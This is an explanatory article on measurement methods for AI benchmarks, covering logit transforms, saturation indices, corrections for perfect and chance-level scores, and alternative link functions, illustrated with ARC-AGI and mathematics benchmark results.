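# Turning benchmark percentages into open-ended capability scales with logit transforms and item response theory

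## Why percentage scores compare poorly across models and over time

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to many models and report the share of the available marks each model earned, usually as a percentage. Most claims about how good a model is, or how fast the field is progressing, rely on these scores. But a percentage is confined between 0 and 100, while skill has no obvious upper limit. To address this, researchers have borrowed two tools from statistics and educational testing. The logit transform converts a percentage into a number with no upper or lower limit. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to jointly estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty.

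ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a set of visual puzzles that appeared in March 2025, is a useful example of a benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An AI model's score is the share of correct answers over a set of 120 unpublished tasks. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle.

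A score depends on both the model and the software that feeds it the tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the same foundation, consists of small interactive games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it when the software let the model carry notes forward, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So two percentages are comparable only if the setups match. Even then, percentages have faults that come from how they are calculated.

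### Floor, ceiling and saturation

A benchmark's usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100%. Its floor is the lowest score it can yield in practice, and its ceiling is the highest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual causes. Blind guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

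ARC-AGI-2 has a kind of floor, even though no system guesses a whole grid by luck. Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise because a system can solve a task or two through some incidental pattern. The original ARC-AGI-1 probably has a ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of model scores on the foundation's tests, has ten entries from June to November 2026 at exactly 98.5%, from three different companies. Perhaps there are a task or two that no current model gets right.

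A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Top scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from near zero to near the maximum in eighteen months. The May 2025 figure below comes from Chollet and colleagues, the December 2025 figure from the year-end review by ARC Prize (2025), and the last two from ARC Prize's table.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Points gained per month since the row above |
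|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (Medium) | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 5.1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 0.8 |

This climb may not be entirely due to better reasoning. ARC Prize suspected in 2025 that models were partly overfitting to the puzzle format, though it could not say how much this helped them. During one verification run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

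*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calculates how saturated a benchmark is from how close its top models' scores are. A score s on n questions carries sampling error, because another draw of similar questions would have given a slightly different result. The paper puts the standard error of a score at roughly √(s(1−s)/√n). The textbook formula divides by n, but the paper uses √n so that a few very large benchmarks do not look far more precise than the rest. It then divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get R, and defines the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the gap is large.

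The five best ARC-AGI-2 scores in ARC Prize's table from June to November 2026 run from 95.8% down to 93.8%, a gap of 2.0 points. With 120 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 9.5 points, so R is 0.21 and the index is 0.96. Akhtar and colleagues class anything from 0.9 up as very high saturation. However, dividing by 120 instead of its square root lowers the index to 0.61, which is only moderate. In their own sensitivity check, this change left the ranking of benchmarks mostly intact but kept only 18.3% of them in the same band, so the band for any single benchmark is uncertain. Still, the top two models on ARC-AGI-2 are 0.8 points apart, or one task out of 120, which is too small a difference to mean much under any formula.

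Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. They listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation despite long exposure, but its late 2026 scores are too high for it to remain an example.

### What kind of number a score is

Whether a five-point gain means the same everywhere depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, for example cold, mild and hot. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the point where water freezes. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvins is twice as hot as 100.

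A percentage is a ratio scale when it measures the share of tasks solved, so sixty solved puzzles count as twice thirty. But people rarely care about those particular puzzles. They read the score as evidence of a quantity that nobody observes directly and that would also affect results on other puzzles and in other work. Statisticians call this quantity ability, and some AI researchers call it capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares it to a chess player's rating, which is a single number inferred from results that helps predict further results.

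Ho and colleagues give each model a single number for ability and each benchmark a single number for difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between the two. They admit that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and use it for simplicity. Even this crude approach is useful because it separates the model's ability from the test's difficulty, which a percentage combines. A raw percentage is at best an ordinal measure of ability. A higher score on the same test suggests a more able model, noise aside, but the size of the difference has no fixed meaning. Whether any other scale does better in this respect is disputed.

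### Points that are not worth the same

A one-point gain can reduce a model's errors by very different proportions, depending on its starting score. On a test of 1,000 questions, moving from 50% to 51% cuts errors from 500 to 490, a 2% reduction, while moving from 98% to 99% cuts them from 20 to 10, a 50% reduction.

For long jobs it is the errors that count. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, that every step must succeed, and that the steps fail independently of one another. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job in 67% of attempts. At 99% it finishes in 82%. At 50% or 51% a step, it finishes roughly once in a million attempts, and the extra point makes no practical difference. (Log-odds, the quantity that the logit transform produces, treat the step from 98% to 99% as much the larger of the two.)

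The same arithmetic distorts trends. Suppose a line of models starts at 50% and halves its remaining errors every year. Its scores run 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.75% and 96.9%. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to 12.5, 6.25 and then about 3, because fewer points remain to be gained. Plotting the percentages makes progress appear to slow sharply, although the models cut their errors by the same proportion each year.

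Something like this happened to ARC-AGI-2 in the second half of 2026. Between July and November, OpenAI's best score rose by only 3.3 points, at about a tenth of the earlier monthly rate. Over the same months, its entries in ARC Prize's table went from 7.78% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gain may come from a more favourable test setup, but GPT-6 Astra, which came between those two models, had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the plainer setup. The slowdown on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence about whether the models' progress slowed, because scores so near the maximum would have risen slowly either way.

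### Ties between unequal models

At a benchmark's floor and ceiling, scores don't even show which model is better. Epoch AI notes that a really bad model and an extremely bad one both get 0%, while a really good model and an extremely good one both get 100%, so a benchmark is only useful for comparing models that score in between.

When a benchmark is too hard for two models, their scores can hide a large difference in capability. In the May 2025 scores listed by Chollet and colleagues, o3 (Medium) and the smaller o3-mini (High) both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but they scored 53.0% and 34.5% respectively on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

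The ten entries that share 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 illustrate the problem at the ceiling. Seven of them also have ARC-AGI-3 scores, which range from 35% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 100% for GPT-6.2. ARC-AGI-3 tests interactive exploration instead of static puzzles, so this spread doesn't necessarily mean that the models differ in the skill ARC-AGI-1 tests. But because ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, we can't use its scores to determine whether they do.

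### Models that never sit the same test

A benchmark is informative only in its middle range, so researchers keep replacing benchmarks, and models from different years often have no benchmark in common. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark usually saturates in one to three years. In the ARC series, for example, the first version dates from 2019 and was a useful test until 2024, the second followed in March 2025, and the third came a year later, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that 2026 is the last year in which the foundation will use the second version for an official contest on Kaggle.

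Percentage scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are not directly comparable. The same model, o3 (Medium), scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in the same month. A typical task takes a person about half a minute on ARC-AGI-1 and a few minutes on ARC-AGI-2, so solving half the tasks is a quite different achievement on each.

Epoch AI has published scores on three mathematics benchmarks of rising difficulty. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME consists of competition problems, and FrontierMath is the hardest of the three. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. No model version in the data has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, and only five have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Comparing an early open model such as LLaMA-7B (11% on GSM8K) with GPT-5 (27% on FrontierMath at its high setting) therefore requires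 using the few models with scores on two of the benchmarks as links, which is roughly how statisticians put benchmarks on one scale.

The wider record is just as patchy. Ho and colleagues assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. The table was this sparse even after they excluded every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

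### Why averaging does not help

Averaging each model's percentages over several benchmarks smooths out some noise, but the result depends on which benchmarks are included, particularly on how many are easy or hard.

In the Epoch AI data, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 47% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 scored 91% and 27%, both models at their high settings. The average rises from 24% to 59%, a gain of 35 points. Adding two easy tests on which both models score close to 100% would cut the gain to about 17.5 points, and so would adding two tests so hard that both score 0%. Progress would appear to have halved, even though the models and their answers to the original tests had not changed.

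The mix of tests can also change which model ranks first. In ARC Prize's table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, against 96.5% and 83.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini leads by 3.7 points on the average of these two tests. It trails by 10 points when the average includes ARC-AGI-3, where it scores 35.0% and Claude scores 72.4%. Some of this reversal surely reflects different strengths, which no choice of scale can remove. But some of it is arithmetical. Both models are near the top of the two older tests, so neither can lead by much there, while the 37-point gap on the third test is large enough to decide the average even though all three tests have equal weight.

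### Where the percentage is already the right number

Percentages do not always need to be transformed. Suppose a firm has a model read 10,000 invoices a month, and a clerk corrects each mistake at the same cost. A rise from 50% to 51% saves the clerk 100 corrections a month, and so does a rise from 98% to 99%. For this firm, the percentage has equal steps and a true zero, and stretching the top of the scale would make the second improvement look more valuable than it is.

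This works because every answer is worth the same and the firm cares only about this task. The test questions must also resemble the real invoices. Under those conditions, even saturation is good news, because a firm whose model reads nearly every invoice correctly doesn't need a harder test. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation a neutral phenomenon, since the best models may bunch together near the ceiling of a valid test simply because they have mastered the task.

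## The logit transform and how to apply it to benchmark scores

Percentages are enough for the firm with the invoices, but anyone who reads a score as evidence of ability needs a scale that does not stop at 0 and 100. The logit transform is a common way to get one. It removes one limit in each of two steps.

### From probability to log-odds

The first step of the logit transform turns a score p, a number between 0 and 1, into odds, p/(1−p), which is the number of successes per failure. A model that scores 80% has odds of 4, because it gets four questions right for each one it gets wrong. As p approaches 1, the odds grow without limit. But odds can't fall below zero, and they are lopsided. Scores of 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%, but their odds, 4 and 0.25, are not equally far from 1, the odds at 50%.

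The second step takes the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p))

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative and falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so taking the log of the odds removes the lower limit too. It also makes the scale symmetric around 50% again. The logit of 50% is 0, the logit of 80% is ln 4 = 1.39, and the logit of 20% is ln 0.25 = −1.39.

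The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1+e^−x), converts a logit x back to a score. Raising e to the power x gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the score. A logit of 2, for example, is a score of 88%.

Joseph Berkson named the logit in 1944 in a paper on bioassay, which measures the strength of a drug or poison by the share of organisms that respond to it. Bioassay has much the same problem as benchmarks, because the share that responds cannot exceed 100% but the dose can keep rising. Berkson modelled the word on "probit", Chester Bliss's 1934 name for a similar transform that uses the normal distribution.

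| Score | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 |

Raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 logits. The same five-point gain from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, and the four-point gain from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. Adding one logit always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, whatever the starting score.

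The line of models that starts at 50% and halves its errors every year improves much more steadily in logits than in percentage points, with yearly gains of 1.10, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.73 logits. These gains approach 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because halving the errors roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer when accuracy is near 100%.

The logit also suits the statistical models used later. Ho and colleagues assume that a benchmark score follows a logistic curve, σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)). Taking the logit of both sides gives slope × (ability − difficulty), which is linear in ability and so much easier to work with. A different curve would need a different transform, and nothing so far shows that the logistic one is correct.

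### Averages on the two scales

On a single benchmark, the transform never changes the order of the models, because a higher score always has a higher logit. It can change the order once somebody averages over several benchmarks. Suppose two models take the same two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean score | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 2.30 |
| Model B | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 1.24 |

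Model B scores higher on percentages, but Model A scores higher on logits. This reversal depends almost entirely on A's 99%, which contributes 4.60 logits, while its 50% contributes 0. If A had scored 92% on the second test, B would have been narrowly ahead on both scales.

Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. If the tests are equally long, the mean score is the share of all the questions that the model got right, which is what a user with a similar mix of work would want to know. The mean logit rises sharply when the error rate on one test gets very low. That makes sense if a fall in errors from 5% to 1% reflects a large gain in ability, but we can't establish that from the arithmetic.

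The mean logit does not convert back to the mean score either. Putting A's 2.30 through the logistic curve gives 90.9%, far above its actual mean of 74.5%, because averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. A's odds on the two tests are 1 and 99, so their geometric mean is √(1 × 99), or about 9.95, which corresponds to 90.9%. B's mean logit converts to 77.6%, almost the same as its mean score of 77.5%, because its two scores are close together and the curve is nearly straight between them. Below 50%, the mean logit converts to less than the mean score. Scores of 1% and 50% average 25.5%, but their mean logit converts to only 9.1%.

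So the result depends on whether we average or transform first. If tests 1 and 2 were two halves of one benchmark, A's overall score would be 74.5% and its logit 1.07, less than half of the 2.30 we get by transforming each half's score and then averaging. Anyone publishing averages in logits needs to state which step came first. For repeated runs of one model on one test, averaging the percentages first is better, since every run estimates the same success rate.

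### Sampling error in logits

For a score p on n independent questions, the textbook standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), without the adjustment that Akhtar and colleagues made for their saturation index. To convert this error to logits, multiply it by the steepness of the logit curve at p. The steepness is the derivative of ln(p/(1−p)), which is 1/(p(1−p)). The result is

standard error of the logit = √(p(1−p)/n) × 1/(p(1−p)) = 1/√(np(1−p))

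On GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, or 0.14 logits. At a score of 95%, the standard error falls to 1.5 percentage points but rises to 0.33 logits.

The standard error of a logit score is √(1/right + 1/wrong), where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so the smaller count has the larger effect. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a model at 95% has made about ten mistakes, and its logit depends mostly on that small, noisy number. One more correct answer raises the logit by 0.02 for a model with 99 right and by 0.70 for a model with 196 right.

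This affects how to read the ARC-AGI-2 slowdown from the previous section. OpenAI's score rose from 92.5% to 95.8% between July and November 2026, a gain of 0.61 logits. With 120 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 0.57 if the two results are independent, and probably somewhat smaller because the models faced the same tasks. Even so, the scores contain little information about how fast the models were improving, so the transform can't recover much.

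Fitting a line to logits by ordinary least squares gives every point the same weight, even though the points near 0% and 100% are the noisiest. If sampling were the only source of error, the right weight would be np(1−p), where n is the number of questions and p is the score as a proportion. On equally long tests, a score of 50% would then count about 5 times as much as one of 95% and 25 times as much as one of 99%.

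Sampling is rarely the only source of error, though. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, cite evidence that randomness in a model's answers can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that different test software can move it by more than 5. On a very long benchmark these effects are larger than the sampling error, so weighting by np(1−p) would rely too heavily on the number of questions. But a five-point difference between setups also spans more logits near 0% and 100% than in the middle, so a fit with equal weights is still suspect near those extremes.

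*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can go. It tested whether chatbots act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. It split the results by 24 styles of user, converted each model's pass rate in each style to a logit, and fitted an unweighted line to each model's logits against the styles' average difficulty. One of its three types of test comes after the user has signalled that the task is finished. This type had 191 test points, or about eight per style. Llama-3.2-8B passed two of them (1.0%), so it passed none in at least 22 of the 24 styles.

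Yet the fitted line accounts for 49% of the variation in that model's logits. Some of this variation comes from the two passes. The rest comes from the correction that Harfi and colleagues used to keep the logits finite, which gives a lower value to zero passes out of ten than to zero out of six. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of these test points, so the correction probably affects the average difficulty in the same way. The fit for this model is therefore weak evidence about how it responds to different users.

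### Scores of 0% and 100%

A perfect score has odds of one to nothing, and its logit is infinite. A score of zero has a logit of minus infinity. No average or fitted line can include either, so analysts replace them with something finite. The replacement has a surprisingly large effect. Here is what happens to a model that gets all 198 questions right:

| Treatment | Logit of 198 out of 198 | Distance above a score of 95% |
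|---|---|---|
| Clip at 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.65 |
| Add one success and one failure | 5.29 | 2.35 |
| Add half a success and half a failure | 5.98 | 3.04 |
| Clip at 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.96 |
| Clip at 0.999999 | 13.82 | 10.87 |

Clipping replaces every score above an upper limit with that limit, and every score below a lower limit with that lower limit. It is simple, but it creates ties. On a 198-question benchmark with an upper limit of 0.99, a model with 197 correct answers gets the same logit as one with 198. *WoW* (2025), a paper on a model that simulates the physical world, sets its limits one millionth away from 0 and 1, so a perfect score gets a logit of about 13.8. In an average of logits, that would far outweigh typical values. It does little harm in *WoW* because the paper's formula divides the logit by a constant and then converts it back to a number between 0 and 1.

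A squeeze moves all the scores slightly inward instead of only the extreme ones. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, replaces p with 0.998p + 0.001, so a perfect score becomes 0.999 and its logit 6.9. Varying the size of the squeeze a hundredfold left the benchmark's estimates of the models, and their ranking, essentially unchanged. But the paper reports that 6.9 is well outside the range of its observed logits, so few if any of its scores can have been at the extremes. The result wouldn't necessarily hold for a table in which the leading models have 100%.

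Any method for handling extreme scores has to work at both 0 and 1. Jacobs and Grobol (2026) study how well language models predict the words people use to complete sentences. Their paper, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, prints a formula that adds a millionth to every probability. This makes the logit defined for a probability of 0, but it raises a probability of 1 to slightly more than 1, which makes the odds negative and the logarithm undefined.

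The half-count correction replaces the percentage with the number of right answers, k, out of n questions, and computes ln((k+0.5)/(n−k+0.5)). This takes the length of the test into account. A perfect score becomes 3.71 on 20 questions and 7.60 on 1,000, which is sensible because a perfect score on the longer test is stronger evidence. Medical and ecological researchers use the same correction when they compare two groups by their log odds ratio, which is the difference between two logits. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (2025) describes it as a popular workaround and notes that some people add 1 instead of 0.5.

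Some analysts correct every score, as Harfi and colleagues do, and others correct only those that would otherwise be infinite. The second practice can go wrong with the larger correction, which adds one success and one failure. If an analyst corrects only the perfect score this way, 198 out of 198 becomes 5.29 and 197 out of 198 becomes 5.28, so answering the last question correctly raises the logit by only 0.01.

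None of these numbers measures how good the model is. A model with a true success rate of 98.5% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 198 questions right. A perfect score is therefore reasonable evidence that the true logit is above about 4.2, but it sets no upper bound. The first four treatments in the table pick different points in that range. With the half-count correction, putting the corrected counts into the formula from the last section at least gives a suitably large standard error of √(1/198.5 + 1/0.5), or 1.4 logits.

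Logistic regression avoids some of these problems by fitting a logistic curve directly to the counts of right and wrong answers. The analyst never has to transform an observed score, and the fit weights each score according to its sampling error. But a model with perfect scores on every test would still have an infinite estimated ability, and a finite estimate requires an assumption from outside the data.

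### A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3

The problem is now a practical one. GPT-6.2 Astra has 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's table of results. Its predecessor had already reached 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These are the best ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table, with their logits:

| Model | Score | Logit | Logit if clipped at 0.999 | Logit if clipped at 0.99 |
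|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | infinite | 6.91 | 4.60 |
| GPT-6 | 99.95% | 7.60 | 6.91 | 4.60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.76 |

GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 0.84 or 3.15 logits, depending on where scores are clipped. Clipping only the perfect score would be worse, because GPT-6.2, at 0.99, would fall below both GPT-6 and Gemini.

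The half-count correction can't be used on ARC-AGI-3 scores, because they aren't counts of right answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how the score is calculated. Each game has several levels, and for each one a model completes, the scorer divides the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. A level's score cannot exceed 115%, and a game's cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count more than earlier ones. The final score is the average over all the games. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the set used for the main results has 55 games.

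The odds therefore no longer compare successes with failures. A model that finished every level of every game, but always with twice the human number of actions, would score 25%, giving it odds of one to three even though it hadn't failed at anything. Without the squaring, it would score 50% and its logit would be 0 instead of −1.10, so the choice of how heavily to penalize extra actions shifts the model by more than a logit.

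A score of 100% also means something looser than it appears to. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as beating every level at or above the human baseline for efficiency. But the allowance of 115% means that good levels can make up for a poor one. In a game with five levels, a model that earns the maximum on the first four needs only 70% on the last, which it can get with about 20% more actions than the person. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 68% more actions. The paper's own text gives 115% as the highest score for a level, so the printed formula is probably a slip.)

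The formula 1/√(np(1−p)) doesn't apply here, with n = 55 or any other number, because there is no count. The usual substitute is to measure how much the scores vary from game to game, but a model with full marks on every game has no variation. The one way to get a count is to use the number of games on which the model got full marks. To the precision of the table, GPT-6.2 did so on all 55. A model whose true rate of full marks is about 95% would do the same one time in twenty, so the result is much weaker evidence than 100.00% suggests, even assuming that the games are independent.

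A large difference in logits can come from a small difference in marks, as it does between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6. The 0.05 percentage points that GPT-6 missed equal less than 3% of the marks for a single game. The same happened at the bottom of the scale when ARC-AGI-3 launched, where the four frontier models in the paper scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. That range spans 1.61 logits, almost as much as the step from 95% to 99%, but equals less than a quarter of the marks for one game.

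There are two better options than choosing a clip. One is to use a harder version of the test. GPT-6.2 got its 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The logits are 0.86 and 1.46, so Claude is ahead by 0.60, and neither score needs clipping. This comparison measures something slightly different, since the standard setup gives the models less help remembering what they have done.

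The other option is to use the action counts themselves. With the more helpful software and at its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, according to ARC Prize. Most of this difference is lost in the score, because a level can't earn more than 115%. The ratio of human to model actions has no upper limit, so its logarithm would still separate models that all score 100%. This measure would cover only the levels that a model completes, but the leading models complete nearly all of them.

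### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

The logit treats 0% and 100% as infinitely far away, and those are the wrong end points for a benchmark whose floor or ceiling lies in between. The standard remedy is to rescale the score before transforming it:

corrected score = (p − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

On a test with four options per question, the floor is 25%, so a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 20% after correction. A model that can solve 20% of the questions and answers the rest at random will get a quarter of the remaining 80% right, which brings it to 40%. In logits, the correction moves the score from −0.41 to −1.39.

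Epoch AI applies both corrections before it combines benchmarks into its index. It found errors in 43% of the questions in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, so the best possible score was 57%. A raw score of 50% is therefore 0.50/0.57, or 88%, of the best possible score, and correcting for this raises the logit from 0 to 1.97.

The formula becomes very sensitive to errors in the assumed ceiling as a score approaches it. The corrected odds are (p − floor)/(ceiling − p), so when p is close to the ceiling, a slight error in the ceiling changes the denominator by a large proportion. Suppose the true error rate in those FrontierMath questions were 40% instead of 43%. The corrected logit would drop from 1.97 to 1.61 for a model with a raw score of 50%, and from 3.31 to 2.40 for a model with 55%.

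ARC-AGI-1 is a harder case because nobody has published its ceiling. The ten entries that share 98.5% have a logit of 4.18 if the ceiling is 100% and 5.28 if it is 99%. If an analyst sets the ceiling at 98.5%, the best score anyone has reached, their logits become infinite, which is the same problem that perfect scores cause.

Noise grows near the floor too. At 40% on 198 four-option questions, the standard error is 0.15 logits without the correction and 0.29 with it, because the rescaling magnifies the sampling error along with the score. At a raw score of 30%, the corrected standard error reaches 0.70. A model that guesses every answer will score below 25% about half the time, which makes its corrected score negative and its logit undefined. Most analysts then clip the corrected score to some small positive number.

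Building the floor into the curve instead of subtracting it from the data avoids this problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a curve from educational testing in which the expected score starts at the guessing rate and rises towards 100%. An observed score of 23% is then treated as chance variation around an expected 25%. The approach assumes that a model always gives an answer. A weak model that leaves questions blank, or answers in a format that the marking software can't read, can score well below the guessing rate for reasons other than chance.

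### Whether the transform improves predictions

One practical way to test the logit transform is to hide some known scores and see whether it helps predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and tried seven transforms in combination with twelve prediction methods. The best method that could fill every gap in the table of scores used logit-transformed scores, and half of its predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score.

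But logits do not always improve predictions. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which looks for small sets of benchmarks that can predict the rest, compared logits with raw percentages and kept the raw percentages. With one of its selection rules, on a table merged from several sources, the predictions accounted for 61% of the variation in scores using raw percentages and only 49% using logits. Logits also did worse with that rule on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table. They improved predictions with some other rules, but on the same table one of these still predicted worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

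The results may be mixed because a fit in logits gives the most weight to scores near 0% and 100%. There, an error that is large in logits may be only one or two percentage points, and reducing it can make the fit worse in the middle of the range, where an error of the same size in logits is many more points. How much this matters depends on how many scores are near the ends and whether the analyst judges the predictions in points or in logits.

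## Other curves that could replace the logit

The logit has a mixed record at predicting scores, which is one reason to consider other curves. In statistics, a link function is the curve that connects a bounded score with an unbounded scale. Replacing the logit with any of the curves below changes the spacing between models on a single test but not their order.

The table below lists the logit and its main alternatives. Here p is the score, x is the position on the scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of the area under a bell curve to the left of x. The last column gives the step from 99% to 99.9% as a multiple of the step from 50% to 90%.

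| Link function | From score to scale | From scale to score | Relative size of the step from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(p/(1−p)) | 1/(1+e^−x) | 1.05 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | Φ(x) | 0.60 |
| Cauchit | tan(π(p−½)) | ½ + arctan(x)/π | 93 |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1−p)) | 1−exp(−e^x) | 0.34 |
| Log-log | −ln(−ln p) | exp(−e^−x) | 1.22 |
| Asymmetric logistic | logit(p^(1/k)) | σ(x)^k | 1.21 for k = 10 |
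| Log error rate | −ln(1−p) | 1−e^−x | 1.43 |
| Log accuracy | ln p | e^x | 0.015 |
| Arcsine square root | arcsin(√p) | sin²(x) | 0.15 |
| Clipped straight line | p | x, held between 0 and 1 | 0.02 |

The choice of curve matters fairly little in the middle of the range. A score of 75% lies halfway from 50% to 90% in logits, and between a third and about two thirds of the way on every other scale in the table. The choice matters much more near the top, where a gain from 99% to 99.9% can be almost nothing or 93 times as large as the gain from 50% to 90%, depending on the scale.

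Some of these scales are not fully open-ended. The log error rate has a minimum of zero but no maximum, while log accuracy has a maximum of zero but no minimum. The arcsine and the straight line have limits at both ends.

### Where right answers come from

One way to choose a curve is to start from how a score arises. Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its ability plus a random disturbance exceeds the question's difficulty. If the disturbance is the sum of many small independent influences, such as the wording of the question and the luck of the model's first few words, it roughly follows a bell curve, and the chance of success follows the probit. A logistic disturbance, which has a similar distribution but is more often very large, gives the logit. Item response theory began with the probit in the 1930s, according to *Exploration and analysis of a generalized one-parameter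 item response model*, and Rasch's model of 1960 replaced it with the logit, which is easier to compute.

The Cauchit allows for far larger disturbances. It is symmetric like the logit but, according to *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026), much less sensitive to extreme values. It might suit a very able model that occasionally misses easy questions, although a ceiling below 100% is a simpler way to allow for that.

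The same curves can also come from how question difficulties are distributed, rather than from chance. Bliss, who introduced the probit, worked with pesticides. Each insect can survive doses up to some limit, and the share killed is the share whose limit is below the dose given. A benchmark works the same way if a model solves every question easier than its ability and fails the rest. The score then follows the probit if the difficulties follow a bell curve, or the clipped straight line if they are spread evenly between an easiest and a hardest question.

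Ho and colleagues start with a straight line, assuming that a score rises roughly in proportion to capability unless the benchmark is too easy or too hard. They then use the logistic curve because they expect the transitions into those extremes to be smooth. The curve is therefore a convenient approximation, and they don't derive it from any account of how models make mistakes.

For tasks with several independent steps, the natural scale is log accuracy rather than the logit. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, its score is p^k and the logarithm of its score is k × ln p, so doubling the number of steps doubles the logarithm. For example, a model that gets 98% of steps right scores 67% on 20-step tasks and 45% on 40-step tasks, and the logarithms of those scores are −0.40 and −0.81.

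The log-log link turns this into an open-ended scale on which going from 20 steps to 40 lowers every model's score by ln 2, or 0.69. In logits, the drop is 0.70 for a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, 0.92 at 98% and 2.22 at 90%. If tasks worked like this, the logit would make longer tasks look especially hard for weak models, even though the extra steps are no different from the others.

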